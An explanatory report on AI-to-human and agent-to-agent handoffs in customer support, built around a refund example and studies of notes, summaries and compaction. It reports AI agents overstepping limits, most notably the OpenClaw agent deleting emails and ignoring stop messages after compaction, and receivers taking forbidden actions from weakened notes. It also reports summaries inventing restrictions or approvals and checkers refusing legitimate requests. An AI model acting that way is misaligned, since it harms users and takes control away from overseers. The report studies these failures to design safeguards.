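Several differences between the experiments may explain why KC and Budathoki's results seem to support passing on the record, while half of Ganz and colleagues' results seem to support withholding it.

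They emphasise different outcomes, to begin with. KC and Budathoki's most consistent finding is about effort, and the GPT pair in *The Handoff Tax* also needed less effort with the record. When Luna handed over to Sol, runs averaged 17 steps with the full record and 25 without it, yet the longer runs solved more tasks. Some of the steps that the record saved may have been checks that Sol needed to make. (The Claude pair offers no support for this, since its runs averaged 74 steps either way.)

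The relative ability of the two agents also matters. None of KC and Budathoki's receivers was obviously stronger than the sender. Devstral, the receiver that solved the fewest tasks with only the files, gained the most from the log, as a weaker receiver did in *The Handoff Tax*.

The experiments also presented the record differently. KC and Budathoki labelled the log as historical notes from a previous agent and told the receiver to verify important claims. In Ganz and colleagues' experiment, the receiver continued the sender's conversation with no indication that another model had written it. When they disclosed the change of model, the share of tasks that Opus solved rose only from 69.3% to 70.5%. But the disclosure didn't include an instruction to check anything, and adding one might have helped more.

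A full record can also be worse than no record if it includes a failure that isn't labelled as one. Zhang and Lin (2026), in *After the Fix*, gave agents the history of one task before they started a related one. In 100 pairs of insurance and consulting tasks, agents completed 42% of the second tasks when they started fresh, 23% when they had the full history of a failed first attempt, and 67% when that history continued through to an accepted correction. The correction made no comparable difference in another set of tasks from banking, law and consulting, so the effect isn't general.

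A bug report contains the whole request from the start, but many jobs don't work that way. Ganz and colleagues also ran 535 tasks in which the user revealed the requirements one message at a time. With the full record, a stronger Claude receiver recovered 86% of the quality gap in these tasks, and a weaker one recovered 31%. On web research questions, where evidence builds up gradually, the stronger GPT receiver recovered 96%. They didn't try withholding the record in either setting, but in the conversations a receiver without it would not have known what the user wanted.

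### Notes written from earlier notes

The coding experiments involve a single handoff, whereas the refund case involves several. In *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood*, Liu (2026) tested a chain of eight agents on 56 puzzles with hidden rules. In one puzzle, the player sees two dials, two buttons and four lamps. The player isn't told that two of the lamps show how to set the dials, that one button starts a timed operation, or that everything stops if the player fails to complete it within three moves.

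Each agent attempts the puzzle once and then writes the next agent a note of at most 300 characters. The starting position changes every time, so only the rules help, and copying the previous agent's moves is useless. The puzzle's designer can state all the rules within 300 characters, and an agent that reads the designer's version nearly always succeeds.

An ordinary chain of notes differs from a single agent with a full memory in three ways: the agent changes, someone compresses the experience into a note, and each later note builds on an earlier one. Liu separated these effects by adding two intermediate arrangements. The scores below, out of five, are averages over the last four attempts by OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol on the ten puzzles where it lost the most.

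| Arrangement | What the next player receives | What the writer of the note can read | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chain | 300-character note | The previous note and the writer's own attempt | 1.65 |
| Chain with the record available to writers | 300-character note | The record of every attempt so far | 3.47 |
| Chain that passes on the record | Record of every attempt so far | No note | 4.29 |
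| One agent throughout | Its own memory | No note | 4.24 |

The total loss is 4.24 − 1.65 = 2.59 points. Changing the agent caused none of it, since fresh agents with the record did as well as one agent with its own memory. Compressing the record once lost 4.29 − 3.47 = 0.82 points. Compressing it repeatedly lost another 1.82 points, or 70% of the total loss, and writing each note from the full record recovered those points without lengthening the note.

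The corresponding share was 82% for GPT-6 Astra but only 40% for the weaker GPT-5.6 Terra, because Terra was worse at summarising even when it had all the information. Liu also chose the puzzles behind these figures because the loss on them was large, which tends to exaggerate the benefit. Across all 56 puzzles, GPT-6.1 Sol's loss was smaller, at 0.64, and it recovered 0.39, or about 61%.

One reason is that a summary can only lose information. It cannot reveal more about the answer to a later question than the full record does, as *From Unstructured Recall to Schema-Grounded Memory* (2026) points out, and nobody knows that question when writing the summary. *ConCise* (2026) applies the same reasoning to a repeatedly rewritten summary. Each version replaces the last, so information about an early fact can only be lost unless somebody looks it up again. *What to Keep, What to Forget* (2026)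 adds that errors may also compound, and predicts that the damage will grow faster than the number of rewrites. If the original remains available, the damage should stay roughly level, because a later writer can recover dropped details.

The gradual loss of facts was only part of the problem in Liu's chains. With GPT-6.1 Sol, a fact that was right in one note was still right in the next 89% of the time. At that rate, a fact would survive seven more notes about 44% of the time (0.89 to the seventh power) if lost facts were never recovered. But a fact missing from one note appeared in the next only 14% of the time. Players can discover some rules only by comparing several attempts, and by then the earlier observations were gone because their writers had no reason to think them important. On puzzles that GPT-6.1 Sol could solve within two attempts, the chain lost almost nothing.

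Better instructions to the writer hardly helped. Liu asked for a revision of the inherited note and, separately, for a ledger of what was confirmed, ruled out and still open, but the scores stayed between 1.57 and 1.98. Allowing longer notes raised the ordinary chain's score to 3.83 at 1,500 characters, with no further gain at 3,000. A team that can't give its agents the full record should therefore allow longer notes before refining the prompt.

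Liu's record contained the screens and actions but not the players' reasoning, whereas in *The Handoff Tax* Opus inherited Haiku's reasoning along with everything else. This difference may also help explain that paper's results, since receivers may benefit from a sender's evidence but suffer from its conclusions. The explanation is a guess, because nobody has compared the two directly and the agents in Liu's chains were all the same model. It would still be a sensible precaution for the shop to keep "the machine did not heat after the reset" separate from "the heating element has probably failed".

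### From test tasks to a support case

Li, Maeda and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Task Takeover Across Agent Handoffs*, come closer to customer service. Just over half of their 739 continuation tasks use a simulated order system, in which the sender may already have changed a delivery address, and the receiver has to continue correctly from there. With GPT-5.4 as the receiver, the share of tasks in which it met every requirement was:

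- 57.9% with the full history;
- 52.1% with a structured note;
- 44.7% with only the most recent messages;
- 42.8% with a prose summary.

The last three were equally long. Some of the prose summaries were cut off to fit, but the structured note still did better than the complete ones, by a smaller margin. The benchmark favours the full history because Li and colleagues kept only tasks that an agent could do well with it. The structured note's advantage over recent messages also depends on how the tasks are marked. When Li and colleagues also checked a field for the order's status, five of the six receiving models got fewer tasks fully right with structured notes than with recent messages, although most of those differences were within the margin of error.

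GPT-5.4 reached 85.3% when it received the correct current state directly. A receiver given the full history still has to work out the current state, which is a good reason to put it at the top of a note even when the full record is attached. But a clear entry doesn't guarantee the right action. In two of 114 runs, the receiver repeated an address change that its note recorded as complete. The shop should therefore have its payment system block a second refund rather than rely on the note.

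Of these results, the finding that a stronger receiver does better without the record is the riskiest to apply to an employee reading a support case. In the coding experiments, the bug report and the edited files remained available whatever else the sender withheld. In a support case, a promise such as the Friday call exists only in the conversation or in someone's note about it. The danger of inheriting a wrong diagnosis may carry over to support cases, and a note can reduce it by marking the sender's opinion as an opinion.

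Liu's puzzles resemble only some support work. A refund amount is like a rule that the player learned at once, because a competent note can pass on either with little loss. A fault that three agents investigate over several weeks is more like the hard puzzles. One customer message might mention that the coffee machine works in the morning, and another that the kettle uses the same socket. Neither detail looks important by itself, so both would be lost in a chain of short notes. Liu does not claim that losses are as large in real work.

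People also read far more slowly than models do. At six characters a word, the median 87,000-character prompt is about 14,500 words, roughly an hour's reading. Most support chats are much shorter, and an employee can read a ten-message exchange in full. But a case that has passed through several agents can easily become too long to read while the customer waits.

Studies of doctors give some evidence on human readers. In *Verifiable Summarization of Electronic Health Records Using Large Language Models*, Verma, Alsentzer and colleagues (2025) had eight physicians answer 19 questions about each of eight patients, sometimes with the medical record alone and sometimes with an AI-written summary as well. The summary made no significant difference to speed (9.45 minutes with it, 10.30 without) or accuracy (86.7% with it, 88.1% without). The physicians still relied on the summary alone for 69.5%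 of the questions. With so few participants, the study could have missed a modest benefit or harm.

If readers trust a note that much, its omissions matter more than its errors. In *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review* (Kahl, Frieden and colleagues, 2026), physicians commenting on 147 AI summaries reported missing information 46 times and invented or wrong information five times. One summary omitted that the patient was being assessed for a kidney transplant. The tool used a 2023 version of GPT-4 that could read only a few notes at once, so the rate is out of date. The true number may also have been higher, since a reader can't notice a missing fact without already knowing it or checking the source. Newer evidence suggests the problem persists. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026), reviewers confirmed an omission in 87 of 565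 real clinical notes written by three AI products.

Notes written by employees wouldn't necessarily be better. In *Comparing artificial intelligence- vs clinician-authored summaries*, which used simulated patient records, GPT-4 was less likely than clinicians to leave out important information, but the clinicians' summaries were more relevant. The clinicians took a median of seven minutes and eight seconds to read a record before summarising it, and few support employees have that long at the end of a chat.

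For most support cases, the best choice is a short structured note that links to the full record. *ESAA-Conversational* (2026) describes a similar design for coding agents, in which the receiving agent starts from a brief handoff file and opens selected parts of the log as needed.

### What to put in the note

Whoever writes the note, human or AI, should work from the full record, not the previous note. Software can copy amounts, dates and order numbers directly, as it did for part of KC and Budathoki's structured notes. *From Unstructured Recall to Schema-Grounded Memory* reports that summaries tend to lose such details, along with rejected options and negatives. The refund case depends on several of these details: $400, by Friday, no $30 fee, no payment yet. A pending approval needs its own field, because *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"* found that a summary can weaken it into a caveat.

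The note should list actions as well as outcomes. In one of Zhang and Lin's comparisons, agents completed 56% of tasks with a summary of earlier accepted work and 67% when they could also see the actions that produced it. In one case the summary included an instruction to set a ticket's type, but the agent set it only after seeing how the earlier agent had done so.

The record of a decision also needs to state what the decision covers. One agent in the same study inherited a financial calculation method that a user had approved for an earlier task. It applied that method to a new request that explicitly asked for a different one, even though it had calculated both answers. If the note said only "collection fee waived", a later agent might waive the fee on the customer's next return too.

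Links to the source let the receiver check an entry, which matters because a sender's account doesn't always match the log. The physicians in Verma and colleagues' study particularly valued the references, though some disliked scrolling to the bottom of the page to find them. A link beside each entry would avoid the scrolling.

Here is a note for when the employee passes the refund to the back-office agent. The returns team and the days are invented to complete the example.

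| Field | Entry for the refund case |
|---|---|
| Current position | Refund agreed but not payable yet. No money sent. |
| Facts | Coffee machine, bought for $400, no longer heats. [order] |
| Done so far | Monday: the AI agent guided the customer through a reset. The machine still did not heat. [chat] |
| Unmet condition | Do not pay until the returns team has checked the photo of the fault. Photo received Monday, not yet checked. If it is unclear, ask the customer for another. [photo] |
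| Commitments | $400 refund once the shop has checked the photo (AI agent, Monday). No $30 collection fee, for this collection only (employee, Monday). Phone call by Friday (employee, Monday). [chat] |
| Your authority | You may pay $400 after the returns team records its check. You may not change the amount, charge the fee or decide whether a refund is due. |
| Uncertain | Cause of the fault. The employee suspects the heating element, but nobody has confirmed it. |
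| Customer | Has described the fault twice and is losing patience. Do not ask for it again. |
| Next steps | Returns team: check the photo. Back-office agent: pay the refund. Employee: call the customer by Friday. |
| Anything else | The customer can receive calls only after 5 p.m. |

The last field is for details the sender can't fit anywhere else. When an employee takes over a live chat, the note should also include the reason for the handoff, as Xu proposes, so the employee knows whether the customer asked for a person or the software had trouble.

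After the back-office agent pays the refund, it should write the next note from the record too. The current position changes to "$400 sent", with the payment reference and the date, and the photo check moves to the work already done. The commitments stay in their original words, with the refund marked as fulfilled and the Friday call as still open. If the chatbot receives that note when the customer writes again, it can confirm the payment and tell the customer when to expect the call.

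## Keeping unmet conditions in force after the handoff

In the note, the employee tells the back-office agent not to pay until the returns team has checked the photo. If the employee had instead written "Refund $400. Photo check outstanding," the note would have mentioned the check without forbidding the payment. The agent could then have treated the check as paperwork for later and sent the money.

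*When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"* gives an example of the same loss. An AI agent has a deadline for sending a supplier summary outside the company. Policy requires a security review first, and a reviewing agent correctly reports that the approval is missing. The handoff note then calls the approval a formality to complete afterwards and says it should not block the deadline. The receiver acknowledges that the approval is missing and asks to send the summary anyway. A check for missing facts would not catch the problem, because the note mentions the approval but no longer requires it before the summary is sent.

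### Five ways to weaken a condition

The paper tested this on invented office tasks, such as exporting customer data, sharing documents and changing audit logs. In all 1,296 episodes, a reviewer with all the information identified the unmet condition, so any failure arose later. A model then wrote a handoff note. The receiver read the note and chose from a fixed list of actions, without access to the full policy or the approval records.

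In the control episodes, the note carried the condition over directly. In the others, the condition went through one of five kinds of rewriting. Applied to the photo check, they might produce notes like these:

- Compression shortens the record, sometimes several times over: "Refund $400, photo received."
- Plan assimilation fits the condition into an existing plan or deadline: "Pay by Wednesday and get the photo checked along the way."
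- Convergence repeats that the risk is low until the objection seems settled: "Everyone agrees that this is a routine refund."
- Ownership deferral leaves the approval to someone downstream: "Check the photo first if you think it necessary."
- Precedent substitution cites a similar case: "We refunded the same model last week."

The experiment measured whether the note still made the restricted action depend on meeting the condition, and whether the receiver chose an action that the original record forbade. A note failed the first test if it turned the condition into a caveat, postponed it, omitted it or left out information needed to act on it.

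| How the condition reached the note | Episodes | Condition weakened | Forbidden action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passed on directly (all controls) | 336 | 0% | 0% |
| Approval left to someone downstream | 120 | 76.7% | 60.8% |
| Repeated compression | 72 | 97.2% | 31.9% |
| Repeated statements that the risk is low | 72 | 76.4% | 33.3% |
| Fitted into an existing plan | 72 | 65.3% | 29.2% |
| Similar past case cited | 120 | 38.3% | 24.2% |
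| Compression that kept the fields | 72 | 27.8% | 0% |

Repeated compression damaged more notes than ownership deferral did but led to about half as many forbidden actions. This may be because 46% of the compressed notes still mentioned a permitted alternative, which gave the receiver something else to do.

### Repairing the note or checking before acting

The paper describes an unmet condition with four fields: the stop status (the action must not go ahead), the prerequisite (what has to happen first), the responsible authority and the permitted fallback.

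The experiment tested repairs on 64 handoff notes, nearly all of them damaged, and ran each note through two receiver set-ups. Some runs added fields to the note. Others left the note unchanged and either changed the receiver's instructions or gave the receiver permission information.

| Repair | Receiver recognised the condition | Forbidden action |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.2% | 85.2% |
| All four fields added | 99.2% | 0% |
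| All except stop status | 40.6% | 7.0% |
| All except prerequisite | 90.6% | 0% |
| All except responsible authority | 92.2% | 0% |
| All except permitted fallback | 91.4% | 0% |
| Note unchanged, receiver asked to check for visible authorisation | 77.3% | 1.6% |
| Note unchanged, receiver strictly required to have authorisation | 85.9% | 0% |
| Note unchanged, receiver shown the result of a permission lookup | 82.8% | 0% |

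Separate runs tested adding a single field to newly written notes. With no field added, receivers took the forbidden action 81.2% of the time. Adding only the prerequisite barely helped (73.4%). As in the supplier example, the receiver knows that approval is missing but not that this should stop it. The rate fell to 21.9% with only the responsible authority added, 10.9% with only the fallback, and zero with only the stop status. If a note has room for just one line about the photo, that line should be "do not pay".

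The authorisation checks prevented forbidden actions almost as well as the full repair, but they left the notes unchanged, and by the paper's measure 95.3% of the notes still failed to keep the condition binding. A check changes only what one receiver does with the text. If the shop's back-office agent checks for authorisation, it will refuse to pay. But if it passes the note to an agent that doesn't check, the second agent may send the money. The first refusal also looks like a success, so nobody has a reason to correct the note.

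Whether a check works also depends on the model that carries it out. *Silence Is Endorsement* (Hu, 2026) found that telling AI checkers to reject unverified claims of approval worked for some models, but others still accepted such claims or began refusing legitimate requests.

The shop should use both kinds of repair. Writing the full condition in the note protects every later receiver, and a check before payment catches a badly written note.

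### How far the rates carry over

The forbidden-action rates depend heavily on the receiver's instructions. By default, the receiver was told to treat the note as authoritative and to use the fallback if the note contained an explicit stop or a duty to check approval. A caveat did not block the action, so a receiver following these rules will often go ahead once a note has turned a condition into a caveat. The mildest authorisation check cut the rate from 85.2% to 1.6%, so the 60.8% for ownership deferral applies to an unusually trusting receiver. The notes were weakened before the receiver read them, so that weakening doesn't depend on the receiver.

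The experiment also created the pressures that weakened the notes, such as a deadline or a colleague the writer could leave the approval to. The 76.7% figure therefore estimates how often a condition weakens when a writer passes approval downstream, not how often writers do that. The rates for compression also varied widely with its form. In a separate test, one light summary weakened 25% of notes and led to no forbidden actions. An ordinary two-step handoff weakened all of them and led to forbidden actions in 54.2% of episodes. With three or four steps and text suggesting that everyone agreed on delivery, forbidden actions occurred in around 80% of episodes.

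Results also varied by model. Across all conditions, including the controls, GPT-5.4-mini weakened 22.7% of notes and never took a forbidden action. DeepSeek-V4-Pro in its thinking mode weakened 64.8% and took the forbidden action in 58.3%. A business should test the models it uses rather than rely on an average of these results.

Adding the fallback also replaced the note's recommended action with a safe one, which might have inflated the repair results. This can't explain the whole effect, because receivers took no forbidden actions even when the repair left the fallback out. The scoring of the notes held up fairly well when five AI judges checked it without knowing how each note was produced. They found the condition weakened in 1.6% of the notes meant to preserve it and in 90.4% of the altered or partly repaired ones. They often disagreed with the original scoring on whether a note named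 the responsible authority, so results for that field are less certain.

Every task contained an unmet condition, so a receiver that always refused would have had a perfect score. The experiment therefore can't show whether a repaired note also lets the shop's agent pay promptly once the returns team has finished. All the receivers were AI agents. A human employee might know from experience that the photo check matters, or might be in more of a hurry.

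### Conditions that disappear from summaries

A condition can also disappear while the same agent keeps the case. When a conversation becomes too long for an AI model to process at once, the software often replaces the earlier part with a summary, a step called compaction. The agent then continues from the summary, much as a new receiver would.

In February 2026, Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta, asked OpenClaw, a personal AI agent, to suggest emails to archive or delete, and added "don't action until I tell you to". This had worked on a small test inbox, but on the real one the agent began deleting emails and ignored repeated messages telling it to stop. Willison, a software developer and blogger, quotes Yue's explanation that the larger inbox triggered compaction, which lost the instruction. Yue was not certain that this was the whole cause. According to Windows Central's *Meta's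 safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*, Yue had earlier deleted every instruction to "be proactive" that Yue could find, but may have missed one.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Context Compaction*, reproduced the failure with a similar instruction. Their agent deleted nothing in 100 sessions before compaction. After compaction, when told only to continue, it deleted emails without approval in 30 of them. It did so in 2 of the 25 sessions (8%) where the summary had kept the instruction, and in 28 of the 75 (37%) where the summary had dropped it. Repeating the instruction straight after compaction reduced the sessions with deletions from 30 to 13. In one session the summary had also redefined the task as deleting promotional emails and spam, which may help explain why repeating the instruction didn't prevent every deletion.

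In their wider tests, the compaction methods kept an average of only 17% of the users' constraints. That figure comes from contexts of about 100,000 tokens (the word fragments that models process), mostly with the constraint in the first message. The methods kept many more constraints in shorter contexts, reaching about 90% in one type of conversation at 10,000 tokens. Compaction is therefore more likely to drop a constraint in a case that runs for weeks or includes long documents than in an ordinary support chat.

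Company rules seem especially easy to lose. Chen (2026), in *Governance Decay*, gave seven models a rule, then a long stretch of other work, then a request that would break the rule. No model broke the rule while it was still in its context. After compaction, models broke it in 30% of runs. For company rules, such as a $100 spending limit, the rate rose from zero to 50%. For general safety rules, such as not revealing a customer's social security number, it rose by only six percentage points, because models often refuse such requests anyway. The photo check is a company rule, and refunding a customer is normally helpful, so a model that has lost the rule has little reason to refuse.

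The model that writes the summary can matter more than the one that acts on it. In a small test by Chen, a GLM model broke the rules in 7% of runs when it worked from its own summaries and in 53% when it worked from DeepSeek's. A shop that tests only its back-office agent could therefore miss the cause of such failures. Chen deliberately made the summaries very short, and failures were less common with longer ones.

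These tasks are also mostly invented, but Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *When Summaries Distort Decisions*, found a related loss in summaries of real company filings. Caveats, comparisons and other context made up 25% of the facts in the filings and 9% in a typical AI summary. When a model judged a company's prospects from the summary instead of the filing, its decision changed in 31.5% of cases, compared with 7% when it reread the filing. Restoring the missing context reversed 37% of the changed decisions, while restoring other omitted facts reversed 16% to 19%. Asking the summariser to keep caveats and comparisons, without allowing it more space, is easy and reduced the changes to 21.2%, but that improvement is too small to rely on for a payment.

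### Keeping conditions out of the summary

Storing conditions separately works better than asking for a more careful summary. In the inbox researchers' design, a small model reads each message from the user, copies any constraint into a list, and attaches the list to every later summary. This design kept over 90% of the constraints in their three main tests. But the model reads only the user's messages. In the refund case the shop set the condition, so the shop would have to add it to the list itself or have the model read its agents' messages too.

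Chen instead put the exact rule back into the conversation after each compaction, and violations under ordinary compaction fell to zero. This did not make the agents overcautious. They completed 99% of permitted actions with the rule restored, compared with 90% when the rule was in the full conversation. *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"* did not test permitted actions, so this result partly fills that gap.

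A rule can lose its effect even if nothing deletes it. *Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents* (2026) found that models follow prohibitions less reliably as a conversation gets longer, but keep following instructions to do something. The paper mainly attributes this to the growing amount of text competing with the original prohibition. The photo condition should therefore appear next to the payment instruction, along with an action to take, such as asking the returns team for its decision.

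Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) argue in *Safe Multi-Agent Behavior Must Be Maintained, Not Merely Asserted* that software should check critical actions against the rules before carrying them out. In their proposal, each rule is a record with its own scope, version and expiry date, and an agent's memory of the rule is no substitute for the record. This requires rules that software can test. Software can easily check whether the returns team has recorded an approval for an order, but a person or another model has to decide whether a photo is convincing.

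If the full condition won't fit in the space available, *Ghost in the Context* (2026) recommends that the system stop rather than silently shorten or drop the rule. A delayed refund annoys the customer, but it is easier to put right than a refund sent by mistake.

### Approvals and requirements that nobody gave

Summaries can also add conditions or approvals that never existed. Chu (2026), in *When Do Summaries Become Instructions?*, compared agents' summaries with a separate record of what the agents were allowed to do. In fresh test runs, the two models tested invented a restriction in 1.2% and 2.4% of summaries and an approval in 0.1% and 1.3%. The true rates are probably higher because AI reviewers checked only the summaries that a program had flagged. Both models were small, so the rates may differ for the models a business would use.

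A false approval is the more dangerous error for a payment. In one case, someone approved renaming a folder and then withdrew the approval. The summary still presented the rename as approved, subject only to a maintenance window, and the next agent renamed the folder in two of four runs. Across two sets of runs, replacing false approvals with neutral text reduced unauthorised actions from 24 to 7 out of 120. Chu combined the two sets only after seeing the results, and all the improvement came from one model, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

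Invented restrictions waste time. If a note wrongly requires a manager to approve a refund, the customer waits for a decision that nobody needs to make. Chu traced many of these restrictions to earlier guesses by the agent, whose instructions included the vague sentence "Some actions need approval." Rewording it to require approval only for actions named in the rules or the user's request reduced the share of summaries with invented restrictions from 1.8% to 0.3% on new tasks. Agents still asked for necessary approvals about as often as before. The change is safe only if the written rules include every necessary approval, because an agent could otherwise skip one.

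### The photo check in four fields

The refund note already puts the photo check in a single entry. Splitting it into four fields makes missing information easier to see and lets software copy each part unchanged into the next note.

| Field | Entry for the photo check |
|---|---|
| Stop status | Active. Do not send any part of the $400. |
| Prerequisite | The returns team records that the photo shows the fault. Photo received Monday, no decision yet. |
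| Responsible authority | The returns team. Neither the employee nor the back-office agent can mark the condition as met. |
| Permitted fallback | Ask the returns team for a decision. If the photo is unclear, ask the customer for another. Neither step needs approval. |

The new prerequisite is stricter because it specifies what the photo check must find before the team can pay. The earlier wording required only that the team check the photo, so they could have seen a coffee machine in perfect order and still met the condition for paying.

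If the team decides that the photo does not show the fault, the condition remains unmet and the case goes back to the employee. If the team confirms the fault, the software should change the stop's status to "met" and add the date and a link to the decision. Keeping the entry lets later agents see that the check has happened, so they don't ask for it again.

The team may also have to reverse its decision, for example if it learns that the photo belongs to another order. The stop status should then return to "active" immediately. The payment system should read the current status just before it sends the money, because the back-office agent may still be working from a note written before the reversal.

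## Checking that the receiver has understood

Software can read the current status of the photo check just before it pays. An employee talking to the customer needs to understand the case, because the customer may ask about something the note doesn't cover. But the documentation for Copilot Studio, Fin and Agentforce doesn't describe any test of whether the employee has understood it.

In their November 2026 paper, Zhu and colleagues propose that a business test the receivers' understanding before relying on a handoff. The receivers would have to explain what the work covers, apply what they have learned, find the right specialist and say which questions remain open. The researchers warn that a receiver can repeat a note correctly without fully understanding it, and that passing the test doesn't authorise anyone to take over. The paper works only through hypothetical cases, so the proposal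 is untested. Hospitals have studied the problem for much longer.

### I-PASS and SBAR

I-PASS is a routine for handing over patients that Amy Starmer and colleagues developed in the early 2010s. Each letter stands for one item:

| Item | In a hospital | When the employee takes over the refund case |
|---|---|---|
| Illness severity | How sick the patient is | The machine is not dangerous, but the customer is losing patience. |
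| Patient summary | What brought the patient in, what has happened since, and the plan | The $400 machine does not heat, a reset failed, and the shop will refund the customer once it has checked a photo. |
| Action list | What the receiver has to do | Decide about the $30 fee and get the photo checked. |
| Situation awareness and contingency plans | What might happen, and what to do if it does | If the photo is unclear, ask for another. |
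| Synthesis by receiver | The receiver repeats the main points aloud and asks questions | The employee states the main points and asks for corrections. |

The synthesis is the only part of I-PASS that comes from the receiver, and it gives the sender a chance to correct a misunderstanding before leaving. Another common routine, SBAR (situation, background, assessment, recommendation), helps the sender get to the point but has no step in which the receiver shows what they have understood. The evidence that SBAR improves patients' outcomes is also weaker than the evidence for I-PASS.

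Hospitals can struggle to keep staff following the full I-PASS routine, which *Addition of CORES to the I-PASS Handoff* calls the method's most evident limitation. If a receiver skips the synthesis, questions alone are a poor substitute. People ask about what they know they have missed, but summarizing the handoff can also expose a mistake they haven't noticed.

### What happened to medical errors

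The best-known evidence for I-PASS comes from nine paediatric training programmes in the United States and Canada. *Changes in medical errors after implementation of a handoff program* (2014) compared a six-month period before the hospitals adopted I-PASS with the same calendar months afterwards, covering 10,740 admissions. Medical errors fell by 23%, from 24.5 to 18.8 per 100 admissions. Preventable adverse events, which are injuries caused by an error, fell by 30%, from 4.7 to 3.3 per 100 admissions.

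Two details support the idea that better handoffs caused the improvement. Injuries that did not result from an error stayed about the same (3.0 and 2.8 per 100 admissions), as expected if the programme worked by preventing errors. The two physicians who classified each incident also didn't know whether it happened before or after the change.

The study had no separate control group, and the nurses who looked for errors knew when the programme had started. Handoffs improved at all nine hospitals, yet errors fell significantly at only six. One hospital, where errors dropped from 54.0 to 29.8 per 100 admissions, had a large influence on the overall reduction, which would have been about 17% without it. Medication errors made up almost half of all errors at the start and barely changed.

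It is also unclear which part of the programme helped. Besides the five items, the hospitals introduced a two-hour workshop, role-play, a publicity campaign, and observation and feedback by senior doctors. A business that copies only the receiver's summary therefore can't expect a 23% reduction in errors.

In *Implementation of the I-PASS handoff program in diverse clinical environments*, Starmer, Spector and colleagues (2023) extended the programme to 32 hospitals, with 18 months of coaching. The share of handoffs with a very good or excellent synthesis rose from 31% to 83%, and harm that trainee doctors attributed to poor handoffs fell by 47%. The harm figure is weaker because it comes from surveys of doctors who knew about the programme, with a response rate of 59%. Several of the researchers had financial interests in a company that provides I-PASS training, although statisticians without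 such ties analysed the data.

In a less encouraging randomised trial, six paediatric intensive care units in Argentina adopted I-PASS in a random order during 2018 and 2019. Staff followed the routine, but preventable adverse events stayed at 60.4 per 1,000 days in hospital. The margin of error ran from a 26% reduction to a 34% increase, so I-PASS may still have had a modest benefit. Intensive care staff may also watch patients closely enough to catch many of the mistakes that poor handoffs cause.

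Other research also shows that better handoffs do not always improve outcomes. *Sustained Improvement in Quality of Patient Handoffs After Orthopaedic Surgery I-PASS Intervention* (Stenquist, Yeung and colleagues, 2022) found that handoffs were still better after 18 months, but readmissions had not changed significantly. AHRQ PSNet's *Meta-analyses of the effects of standardized handoff protocols* (2017) reports that standard routines improve patients' outcomes, though they can take longer and people still leave things out. *Physician inpatient handoffs* (2025), a review, found mixed evidence and few randomised trials.

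I-PASS probably prevents some errors where handoffs were already poor. There is much stronger evidence that training and feedback can get receivers to summarise what they have heard, which is the part a support team would copy.

### Comparing the worker's report with the system's log

A receiver's summary can show that the receiver misunderstood the sender, but not that the sender was wrong. If the employee writes in the note that the returns team has approved the photo when it hasn't, the back-office agent can repeat the note accurately and still pay too early.

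Bishop, Stull and colleagues (2026), in *Structured State Reconciliation for Human-AI Task Handover*, address this by comparing the outgoing worker's report with the system's log. Their method has five steps:

1. Software turns the log into short factual statements, and a language model puts the worker's report into the same form.
2. The software matches people and things across the two accounts, for example by working out which patient "someone in the west hall" is.
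3. It labels each statement as confirmed by both accounts, present in only one, or in conflict. If the accounts conflict, it keeps both versions and records where each came from.
4. It removes anything that later events have made out of date, such as a patient's need for medication that has since arrived.
5. A language model writes the handoff report from the remaining statements.

For the refund, the comparison might look like this:

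| Subject | System log | Employee's report | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payment | Nothing sent | Nothing sent | Confirmed |
| Photo | Waiting for the returns team | Approved | Conflict: ask the returns team |
| Phone calls | No entry | Customer is free only after 5 p.m. | Employee's report only |
| Arrival of the photo | Monday, 10:42 | Not mentioned | Log only |

In the version that Bishop and colleagues tested, these labels appear only in the underlying data, not in the finished report. They suggest showing the labels in future, and the shop should do so. Otherwise the back-office agent would receive a single confident statement about the photo, with no sign that the two accounts disagree.

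For the test, 13 students each played a ten-minute game in which they ran errands for five patients in a simplified hospital. A memory task interrupted them halfway through. At the end they had five minutes to write a report for whoever would take over. The log recorded their movements and deliveries but not what the characters told them. Bishop and colleagues then estimated how much searching each report would save the next player, and how much effort its false statements would waste.

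The players' own reports saved a median of 159 units of searching, and the reports that combined both accounts saved 549. The searching wasted because of false statements fell from 136 units to 46. When the same model, GPT-4.1-mini, received both accounts in a single prompt, its reports saved about as much searching, but their false statements wasted 180 units. The model repeated the players' mistakes and added some of its own.

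The case for the method is weaker than these figures suggest. Reports based only on the log contained almost no false statements. Their median error score, which counted false information three times as heavily as missing information, was lower (275) than that of reports based on both accounts (370). A newer model, GPT-5.6 Terra, did about as well with a single prompt (203) as with the separate steps (233). With current models, the main reason to keep the steps separate is that people can inspect the conflicts.

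No receiver took over any of the games, so the savings are estimates from a formula. The log was always right, whereas a real payment system can be out of date. The method also had no place for advice, which made up 35% of the average player's report. In a shop, such advice could be a remark that the customer will leave if anyone suggests another reset. The handoff should keep these remarks in the employee's own words, next to the checked facts.

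### Handover notes drafted by language models

Hospitals have started using language models to draft handover notes, and Bishop and colleagues summarise three studies of this. Hartman and colleagues (2024) compared AI-written emergency department notes with physicians' notes and concluded that the AI notes could be useful but needed careful safety evaluation. Emergency staff who reviewed AI summaries for Genes and colleagues (2025) found omissions and mischaracterisations. R. J. Chen and colleagues (2026) reported that several hospitals in Taiwan saved time on nursing notes while using tightly constrained prompts and requiring nurses to verify the text.

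That last safeguard works because the nurse knows the patients and can notice what the draft leaves out. An employee who has just taken over a chat from an AI agent can't check the note from memory. The best person to ask is the customer, who was there for the whole conversation.

### A procedure for taking over a live chat

The following procedure adapts the receiver's summary to customer service. The hospital studies support the general idea, but a business should test the details on a sample of its own chats.

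The employee should first read the customer's latest message and the reason for the handoff, looking for anything urgent. For example, a mention of an electric shock should be dealt with before a refund. The employee should then read the promises and unmet conditions, since a careless reply could break either. The employee can look up the rest when it becomes relevant. All of this should be on one screen. Bishop and colleagues cite research in which junior doctors relied more on memory when information took longer to check, and made more errors as a result.

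Some questions only the shop can answer. If the AI agent is still available, the employee should ask it:

- What exactly did you promise the customer, and on what conditions?
- What actions did you take, and did the system confirm each one?
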